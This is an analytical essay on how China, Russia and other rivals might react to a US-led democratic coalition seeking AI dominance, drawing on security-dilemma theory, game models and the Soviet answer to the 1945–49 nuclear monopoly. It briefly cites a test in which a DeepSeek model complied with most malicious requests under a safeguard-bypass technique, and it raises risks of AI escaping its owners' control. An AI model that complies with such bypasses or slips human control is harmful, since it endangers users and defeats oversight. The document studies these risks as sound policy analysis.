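# How rival states would read and respond to a democratic coalition seeking dominance in AI

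## The strategy of a democratic AI coalition

A democratic AI coalition is a proposed group of democracies, led by the United States, that would pool their advantages to stay ahead in advanced artificial intelligence. Its advocates want the group to gain and keep a large lead over China and Russia, and to use that lead to set the terms on which other countries take part. Only parts of such a coalition exist so far. The United States and some of its allies restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and since December 2025 the US State Department has led Pax Silica, a grouping on AI and chip supply chains that now has more than two dozen members. Whether the strategy could work depends a good deal on what powerful states outside the coalition would do while it was building its lead.

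Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in every field that matters strategically. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to chips, chipmaking equipment or models abroad.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against any rival and keep that position. Ordinary military superiority is a much smaller advantage. The United States has outspent every other country on defence for decades and still cannot dictate to a nuclear-armed Russia or China. Many people in the debate think that sufficiently advanced AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, and that belief makes the stakes much higher than in an ordinary contest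 over technology.

### The strategy step by step

The best-known statement of the strategy is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The physicist Max Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an attack on the idea published the same month, quotes the central passage at length. Under the plan, which Amodei called an "entente", a coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, scales up its AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then uses its lead to gain "robust military superiority" (Amodei's "stick") and to offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in exchange for their support (his "carrot"). As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain and agreeing to "give up competing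 with democracies". Amodei likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, explains in more detail how each step would work. Secure supply comes first because advanced chips depend on a few firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. China's chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and cannot make high-bandwidth memory at scale. In principle, then, those five governments can keep China from getting the best hardware if they act together.

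The controls have gaps. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies have also trained models on controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US law allowed this because it covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In November 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster reported that a new US rule requires licences for much of this. In what Anthropic calls distillation attacks, Chinese developers also open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services, collect the answers and train their own systems on them. Anthropic wants governments to close all three gaps.

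If they succeed, the lead should grow by itself. More compute lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, and the resulting models then do part of the work of designing their successors. Anthropic therefore thinks the United States and its allies could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, so that China would not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

The coalition then has to turn its lead into other kinds of power. In the company's favourable scenario, American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese AI firms sell to little more than "a narrow group of autocracies", and an "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. Partners join because the leader offers the best technology, and they enlarge its market by buying from it and use their votes to help it write the rules. Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade, AI governance and strategic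 competition generally.

The 2026 paper is more cautious than the 2024 essay about the outcome. Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead foresees an "ongoing contest for advantage" in which democracies get favourable terms. The paper focuses almost entirely on China, which it describes as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories working at the frontier. Russia does not fit this framing well, because it is a nuclear power that the coalition would exclude but is hardly a competitor in AI.

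### From essays to policy

Amodei was not the first to make this kind of argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and Tegmark counts him among those who were pushing the entente strategy. The idea gained establishment backing that December, when *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urged the United States to work with its allies to "secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute that published the paper with the Hoover Institution, and his three co-writers included Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

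Official policy has adopted parts of this strategy, with more emphasis on commerce. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration promoted the export of American chips, models and software as a package, so that other countries would build on American rather than Chinese technology. Pax Silica followed in December.

The company versions of this strategy have become blunter. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) supported "arming democracies with the tools needed to defeat autocracies". Anthropic's standing policy covers AI as a whole, not only chips, and favours "limiting the ability of authoritarian regimes to develop and deploy it". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026), Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), again called for a coalition of democracies that shares supply chains, denies them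 to adversaries and tightens chip controls. It compared a country with AI facing one without it to Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

### The case for a lead, and an objection

The advocates' best argument is that a large lead gives the side ahead more time to make AI safe. Anthropic argues that when two sides are nearly level, companies on both feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A side that is a year or two ahead can pause to examine a model that seems dangerous, and it can also bargain. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead.

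The rest of Anthropic's argument is about how the possible leaders differ. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and some of those people refuse. Powerful AI could remove that limit, both at home and in every country that buys the system. Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories published any safety evaluations in 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

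These figures support the claim that Chinese laboratories have been laxer. They provide much less evidence about whether an American lead would lead to more caution, since the plan does not require the leader to spend its spare months on safety. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and American laboratories are still releasing much more capable models. Anthropic also sells such models, and the measures it recommends would hold back some of its competitors. Its argument could still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

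Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses" in a data centre to describe a vast number of expert-level AI systems working together. If one country's military controlled this and other countries had nothing equivalent, he writes, they would be "outsmarted at every turn", as in a war between humans and mice. He gives this as a reason to prevent a Chinese lead, but the reasoning holds for whichever country is ahead, and officials in Beijing and Moscow can apply it to a democratic lead. Amodei does accept that democracies might abuse AI and that they should arm themselves "carefully and within limits", but he is mainly concerned about governments using it against their own citizens.

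Tegmark objects to the strategy because he considers the race to AGI a "suicide race". The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he expects both sides to lose this race if either one finishes, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that a Western bid for dominance virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners. He wants each country to set binding safety standards out of self-interest, develop AI tools that people can control, and hold back AGI until someone can show that it is safe. Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that losing control is possible, but they disagree with him over whether a leader with time to spare could avoid it.

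### How large the American lead is

The lead is very large in compute but small in models. Anthropic cites an estimate, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study puts the future American advantage in compute over China's whole AI sector at roughly eleven to one if Washington tightens its controls.

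*China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in April on a Stanford study that had reached that conclusion. Four weeks later, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were "at least several months ahead", while noting that such estimates are uncertain. Both may be right, since a lead of a few months can show up as a small difference in test scores. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are still American, and the best publicly downloadable Chinese models trail them by some months. Comparisons of public models can understate the gap because American companies do not release everything. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Even so, a public lead of some months is well below the 12 to 24 months Anthropic is aiming for, and very far from a decisive strategic advantage.

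Anthropic argues that a large advantage in chips has produced only a small one in models because of smuggling, rented data centres and distillation, which implies that better enforcement would widen the gap. If Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through talent and efficiency, enforcement will achieve less. Anthropic rejects that possibility on the ground that finding efficiencies itself takes compute, but the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) likens the company's writing on China to religious dogma and criticises its "unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". The dispute matters a good deal for the strategy because the 12-to-24-month target assumes that Anthropic's explanation is mostly correct.

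### Pax Silica and the coalition on paper

Pax Silica is the closest that governments have come to building the proposed coalition. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its nonbinding founding declaration in December 2025. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), the members cooperate on critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure to reduce their dependence on vulnerable suppliers. Their main concern is dependence on China.

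Pax Silica's largest expansion came in June 2026. The European Commission signed for the European Union, promising in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) to work with partners on "AI and supply chain security". Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan and several Latin American countries joined in the same week. By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories, and 35 countries supporting a looser statement on widening access to AI.

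Several of the members are not democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies whose rulers do not answer to voters, Kazakhstan is an authoritarian republic, and a single party has governed Singapore since independence. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed the initiative, praised Israel and Qatar for agreeing that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Gulf states bring capital and cheap energy, and Kazakhstan has minerals. Including these countries makes sense for building a supply chain, but it weakens the claim that the grouping exists to keep powerful AI under accountable control. Amodei himself worries that non-democratic governments could seize large data centres in their countries and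 use the AI running on them.

Some obvious candidates have not signed, including Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips and attended the founding summit. Singapore and Kazakhstan have signed, but they have also joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, the intergovernmental body that China founded in July 2026.

Pax Silica also does much less than the proposed coalition would. A smaller group of ten members, including Qatar and the Emirates, went further in a pact signed in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. According to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, they intend to protect sensitive technologies, especially any that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications networks. They plan five working groups. The text does not name China, though it refers to economic coercion and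 unauthorised technology transfers. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times (2026), in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, could not establish from public records how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

This amounts to the first step of Amodei's plan and a little of the second. The members do not pool their compute or their models, and they have no joint military programme. National export laws, chiefly American ones, deny chips to China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers nevertheless see the beginnings of a tougher arrangement, calling the grouping a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

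The benefits of joining the coalition are uncertain even for members. In June 2026, shortly before the summit at which Helberg welcomed the new signatories, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that partners were hedging as a result. The European Union stressed its digital sovereignty, meaning control over its own AI infrastructure, which Helberg dismissed as "backward and counterproductive". Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said that his country sought "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners, and that it was "too early to tell" what the American decision would mean for that goal.

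## Why one side's lead frightens the other

Advocates of the coalition describe its lead as protection, but governments outside the coalition can see that lead as a threat to their survival, even if nobody in Washington plans to use it against them. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. What one state does to be safer makes others less safe, so they respond, and all of them may end up worse off. Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why the problem is severe in some situations and mild in others.

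The British navy before the First World War is one example. Britain wanted a fleet that could keep its shipping lanes open. Any fleet able to do that could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, British leaders thought it could only be meant for attacking them.

According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when states fear that a rival could ruin them by exploiting their restraint. A state that can survive a broken agreement or a surprise attack can wait to see what others do, but a more vulnerable state has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. Becoming much stronger than everyone else does not solve the problem, because a state that is safe from the others is also in a position to exploit them. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage would be in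 this position. Its good intentions would only partly reassure others, since leaders cannot bind their successors.

### Offence, defence and AI

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that destroying an opponent's army and taking its territory is easier than defending one's own. If so, states gain by striking first and cannot safely wait for clear evidence of a threat. In 1914, European governments wrongly believed that offence had the advantage, which added to the pressure to attack. The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. The danger is greatest when offence has the advantage and states cannot tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

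Nobody has established whether AI favours attack or defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but it treats the overall balance as an open question. The term "offence-defence balance" is also unclear. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that some writers mean the relative cost of attack and defence, while others mean the amount of damage or how easily one state can coerce another. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the American research institute RAND, the political scientist James Fearon guesses that AI might help the defender in conventional war. Better surveillance and targeting should hurt attackers more because they have to cross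 open ground.

AI does worse on the second variable. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A model that helps engineers find and fix flaws in a bank's software can also find flaws in a rival's networks. Governments can count planes and missiles, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that they have only imprecise measures of what an AI system can do. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both could enter a war expecting to win.

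When states cannot judge a rival's intent from its weapons, they look for other signs, such as how much power it wants. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States insisted on limiting Japan to 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers. Japan wanted 70%. Jervis quotes a Japanese spokesman who said that the difference would make an American attack possible, and that by insisting on it the Americans seemed to be keeping that option open. A coalition that announces "robust military superiority" as its goal invites the same conclusion. It may want that margin purely for safety, but its rivals have no direct way to check.

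### Is the rival frightened or ambitious?

People who accept everything above can still disagree about what drives a particular rival. In what political scientists call the spiral model, the rival arms because it is afraid, so pressure backfires by making it more afraid. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious whether or not it is afraid, and weakness encourages it to go further. Tegmark's warning that a Western bid for dominance virtually guarantees a Chinese one follows the spiral model. Anthropic follows the deterrence model when it predicts that an overwhelming AI advantage would deter aggression.

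The spiral model explains a good deal about the outbreak of war in 1914, but Britain and France then applied its lesson to Germany in the 1930s, when it did not fit. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. By late August 1939 the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could not "see any way of accommodating him". Better information made war more likely in this case because the conflict was real.

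Even the Cold War is a disputed example of the security dilemma. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls that Jervis himself later argued that the dilemma did not cause it.

The evidence on AI is easy to misread. If China speeds up its chip programme after new export controls, that fits both models, because a frightened state and an ambitious one would each do it. China's behaviour when pressure eases is more informative, since a frightened state should slow down or accept mutual limits, while an ambitious one should press on. It also matters whether a programme began before the pressure that supposedly caused it, and whether the rival is building things that only an attacker would need. Records of what leaders say in private would be better evidence still, but outsiders rarely see them in time.

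Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, by racing, the United States could create the competitor it is trying to defeat. A state can also be frightened and ambitious at once, and then neither pressure nor reassurance will work well alone.

### The commitment problem

Even if each side understood the other perfectly, war could still follow if one of them expected to become much weaker. The rising state would like to avoid a war, so it promises to treat its rival well in future. But once it is stronger it will have an incentive to break that promise, and the declining state knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war in this way even when neither side is mistaken about anything.

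A simplified version of his model shows how it works. Two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 in each period. War destroys a fraction d of the flow for good, and the winner takes all of what is left. The declining state would win a war with probability p today and p′ in the next period. The discount factor, δ, is how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now. Fighting now is then worth

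p(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If the declining state waits, it gets whatever share s the rising state concedes today. After that, the rising state has to give it only as much as it could expect from a war on the new, worse terms. Waiting is therefore worth

s + δp′(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

In an illustrative case, p = 0.5, p′ = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, so the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 5%. If a conventional war destroys 20% of the benefits, fighting now is worth 8.0 to the declining state. Waiting is worth s + 0.76, which is at most 1.76 because s, the share it gets today, cannot exceed 1. The declining state would therefore do better to fight even if the rising state gave up everything today.

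If a nuclear war would destroy 90% of the benefits, fighting is worth only 1.0, and waiting is worth 0.095 plus the concession made today. A concession of 0.905 is therefore enough to keep the peace.

The second formula is unfavorable to the declining state because it assumes the rising state keeps everything the two states save by not fighting later. In Powell's own version, those savings go to the declining state. The table compares the two versions.

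| Share of benefits that war destroys | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting can be worth if the rising state keeps the later savings | Most that waiting can be worth if the declining state keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0 | 1.76 | 5.56 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.095 | 18.2 |

Whichever state keeps the savings, the declining state still fights the conventional war and can still avoid the nuclear one. Between these extremes, its choice depends on who keeps them. If the declining state does, it prefers war only when war destroys less than about 29% of the benefits. If the rising state does, the declining state may prefer a war that destroys as much as 89%. So the terms a coalition would offer after winning affect how dangerous the period before its victory is.

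A state's decision to fight also depends on how likely it thinks the shift is, because nobody can be sure that AI will shift power this much. Suppose that the nuclear-armed state gets an even split today (s = 0.5) and that the shift may never come. If the state can count on only the value of a war even when power stays the same, it should fight once it thinks the shift is more than about 53% likely. If it would keep its half for good as long as power stayed the same, the threshold rises to about 96%. With the same lasting half but the less destructive conventional war, the threshold falls to about 23%. A state will therefore accept a lot of risk if it has a good position to protect and expects a war to be terrible. A coalition that tells its rivals they are about to lose everything makes them think the shift is more likely, which brings them closer to fighting.

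The model leaves out several things that matter for AI. In the model, war settles the contest permanently, but an attack on data centres might delay a programme by only a year or two. Sabotage is also much cheaper than war, so the risk of preventive attack does not depend only on the calculation above. Each state in the example acts as one person, although Powell shows elsewhere in the article that a faction may start a war because victory would help it stay in power. The example also has no outcome in which AI escapes everyone's control and both states lose.

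Another gap is the assumption that the shift in power happens on its own. The coalition would be choosing to cause it, and could choose a smaller or slower one. Limiting its own lead might reassure a rival more than promising to behave well once ahead, although the rival would still need some signal that the limit was real, one that a bluffing coalition would be unlikely to send.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

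*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence from two assumptions used to support it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival. If both are true, the paper argues, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

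War is the most immediate danger. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the AI project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing. The United States could also try to hide the project, but very large data centres are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, which would leave no spare time for safety. If the rival could steal the technology, the lead would disappear, but preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

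The same assumptions imply a higher risk of losing control. A gradual advance would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress, which is when developers would find a system hardest to control. A system that could defeat other great powers could also defeat its owner. Even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman think this would threaten the liberal democracy that the race was meant to protect.

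They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their made-up example of a trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so verification would not have to be perfect.

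The conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs, however. If the payoff for holding back alone is −100 instead of 0, a state needs to be about 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Katzke and Futerman treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case, which suggests a large loss. They could reply that a mutual race is nearly as bad, because it may end in war or loss of control. If so, the required confidence falls again. But if winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Many advocates of a democratic lead probably do value winning alone more, because they think their side could control the technology and would use it well.

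*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea with a more general model. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The results depend on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would do and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. The trust dilemma is only one of four possible outcomes. If catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. If the gap is small and both fear losing the race more than they fear catastrophe, both race. In the fourth outcome, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

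Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely. Even so, the co-authors' model supports that campaign only under certain conditions. They acknowledge that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but expect this to improve as fear of losing control grows. Katzke and Futerman have shown that the usual case for racing is incomplete, but not that every rational government would prefer to stop.

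The argument also applies less directly to a coalition that wants a broad technological lead. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence. A rival may not see the difference, particularly as companies in the leading country say publicly that they expect their ordinary commercial work to lead to superintelligence.

### Does a larger lead make the race safer?

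Anthropic's main argument for a large lead is that the side ahead would have time to be careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines this argument using a model of two states racing to deploy a risky technology. The states gain knowledge at an uncertain rate, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy what it has, in either a safer version or a more capable one. Choosing capability over safety raises a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

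The effect of a lead depends on enmity, meaning how badly each state wants to stop the other from winning. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, the laggard does not gamble, and shared risk is lower than it would be if the laggard caught up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, shared risk would fall if the laggard caught up. While it is behind, it cuts corners because this is its only chance of winning, and the leader may take more risks in response.

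A lead can be large enough to alarm a rival without being large enough to make it give up. China may well be alarmed but unwilling to give up, since its laboratories are not far behind and it has reasons to fear an American victory. The lead Anthropic wants could give American developers more time, as Anthropic argues, but it could also encourage Chinese developers to take greater risks, which Anthropic's argument does not cover.

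Stafford and colleagues find that making a technology somewhat safer sometimes raises the total risk, because states respond by deploying more dangerous versions of it. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk. In their model, more enmity never makes the race safer. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause becomes easier when the winner gains less over the loser. The two models differ on when a close race is dangerous, but both suggest that making defeat less frightening would help. That is hard to combine with a strategy whose stated aim is to isolate adversaries until they give up competing.

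### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Much of the fear in these arguments comes from the idea that advanced AI could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to do this. Nuclear weapons let a weak state destroy a strong state's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. AI could make the United States far richer and its conventional forces far better without changing this.

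A state could escape the threat of retaliation only by destroying its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or by stopping nearly every weapon the rival launched in return. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test realistically. The target could add decoys, move its forces at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable those systems for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before they recovered.

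Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could overwhelm the defence by firing enough of them along with decoys. It could also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country or delivering them with underwater drones. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences could not stop. Fearon grants that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat his argument, but he considers that fanciful.

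If he is right, a rival's chance of protecting its most important interests would not fall from one in two to one in twenty, and there would be much less reason to race or attack. I find his argument fairly persuasive about conquest.

It applies less to a coalition that used AI to dominate the world economy or to undermine a rival government from within. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda and subversion more effective, though he thinks they are more likely to produce widespread distrust than control.

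His reassurance also works only if leaders believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail could attack. Rendall and colleagues add that such fears could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if a successful first strike were impossible.

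Fearon accepts that threatened states would respond by building more weapons, hiding them in new places and perhaps programming missiles in advance so that nobody could interfere with them after launch. These measures could preserve deterrence, but they would be very expensive, and some would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

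## How the Soviet Union answered the American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up on terms it had largely written itself. This is the closest precedent for the coalition's strategy. The Soviet Union was the powerful outsider, and its archives now show a good deal about how its leaders responded. But this is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) warn in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they focus more on how leaders reasoned than on the result.

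### The crash programme

Joseph Stalin knew about the bomb long before Hiroshima. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a secret British report that found a uranium bomb feasible. German troops were then driving towards Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the police and intelligence services, suspected a trap. A year later, in the State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942), Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume its research on nuclear fission. The project was still small in early 1945. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, estimates that it then employed at most about a thousand people. That May, Beria and the project's scientific head, the physicist Igor Kurchatov, asked for only 400 more.

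After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic bomb project. The edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), which Stalin signed on 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, put Beria in charge of a nine-member Special Committee. The committee controlled everything from prospecting for uranium to building the bomb, and outside organisations needed special permission to interfere or ask questions. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

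The evidence is mixed on whether fear or ambition drove Stalin. His atomic programme began before the American bomb existed but was tiny until Hiroshima, so the American bomb explains the programme's speed and size much better than its existence. The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme followed a similar course. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended building a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the first Soviet atomic test and did nothing. When President Truman announced an American hydrogen bomb programme early in 1950, Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them within weeks.

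The United States also tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, set out to control the world's supply and claimed in December 1945 to have about 90% of the uranium and thorium. He had assumed that the Soviet Union had only poor ore and could not process it quickly. American troops removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was about to pass to Soviet control. Soviet officials at first did not know where they would get enough uranium. Then a search party found 100 tons hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year, and in 1946 prospectors found very large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany.

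The failure to deny the Soviet Union uranium ore does not imply that export controls on chips will fail too, because advanced chips have to be manufactured and are harder to replace than ore. But it does show the risk of forecasting a rival's progress from its current shortages. Groves based his estimate of the American lead on the ore the Soviet Union lacked in 1945, and the Soviet Union spent the next four years looking for more.

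### Espionage

In the edict of 20 August, Stalin also told Beria to organise foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. The best source, Klaus Fuchs, was already in place as a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. He had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have discovered, because they had no samples to test. Kurchatov hid the source of such information from his colleagues, many of whom believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems.

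In August 1945 the US government gave the Soviets some help openly when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had made the bomb. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the project's cost and define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies.

On 21 June 1946, Stalin's government ordered a plutonium bomb to be ready for testing by 1 January 1948 (*Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525*). Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov explain in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that such short deadlines were possible because Soviet scientists had the American designs and could work on many parts at once. They still had to check everything with their own experiments. Trouble with the first plutonium reactor shut it down for a year, and the test took place on 29 August 1949,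 almost 20 months late but far earlier than most American analysts had expected.

Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without spies, though more slowly. If he is right, better security would have delayed the end of the American monopoly but not prevented it.

### Refusing to look frightened

Besides building its own bomb, the Soviet Union sought to stop the United States from gaining any diplomatic benefit from the American one. Stalin belittled the weapon in public, telling the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. In private he accused his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, of being too soft on the West. He reasoned that if the Americans and British thought they could intimidate the Soviet Union, they would keep trying.

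This worked fairly well. James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, had expected the bomb to strengthen his position in negotiations. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that by the end of 1945 he had realised it was not helping and had turned to pursuing international control instead.

Stalin could be firm because he did not expect a war soon. The United States was sending its soldiers home, and he thought the next great war was 20 or 30 years away. He invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. American atomic forces were also much smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher ones.

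| Year | US weapons, Department of Energy | US weapons, Gartner | Soviet action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Crash programme begins (August) |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Proposal for a ban, then a deadline for the first bomb (June) |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | New proposals on inspection (June) |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Blockade of West Berlin begins (June) |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Blockade ends (May); first atomic test (August) |

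By the official count, the whole American arsenal of 1949 had an explosive power of about 4.2 megatons, while a single American hydrogen device yielded about ten megatons in 1952. Holloway cites a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov that concluded that even the thousand or so bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. The monopoly was therefore never a decisive strategic advantage. Stalin stood up to a rival that could have hurt his country terribly but probably could not have conquered it, so his example is weaker evidence of how a government would behave if it faced conquest.

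He also thought that large conventional forces could make up for the lack of a bomb. Soviet armies stayed in Germany and Eastern Europe, within reach of allies that the United States could not have defended on the ground. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, Washington would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls because of these forces. Each side's strength gave the other a reason to keep its own, as in Jervis's account of the security dilemma.

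Moscow also campaigned for peace. Communist parties and their sympathisers held large congresses in Wrocław in 1948 and Paris in 1949, and in 1950 they collected signatures for the Stockholm Appeal, which demanded an unconditional ban on atomic weapons. The campaign drew on many people's sincere fear of nuclear war and made any American use of the bomb politically harder. The Soviet government had little to lose by calling for a ban, because it had no bombs to give up until the last months of 1949.

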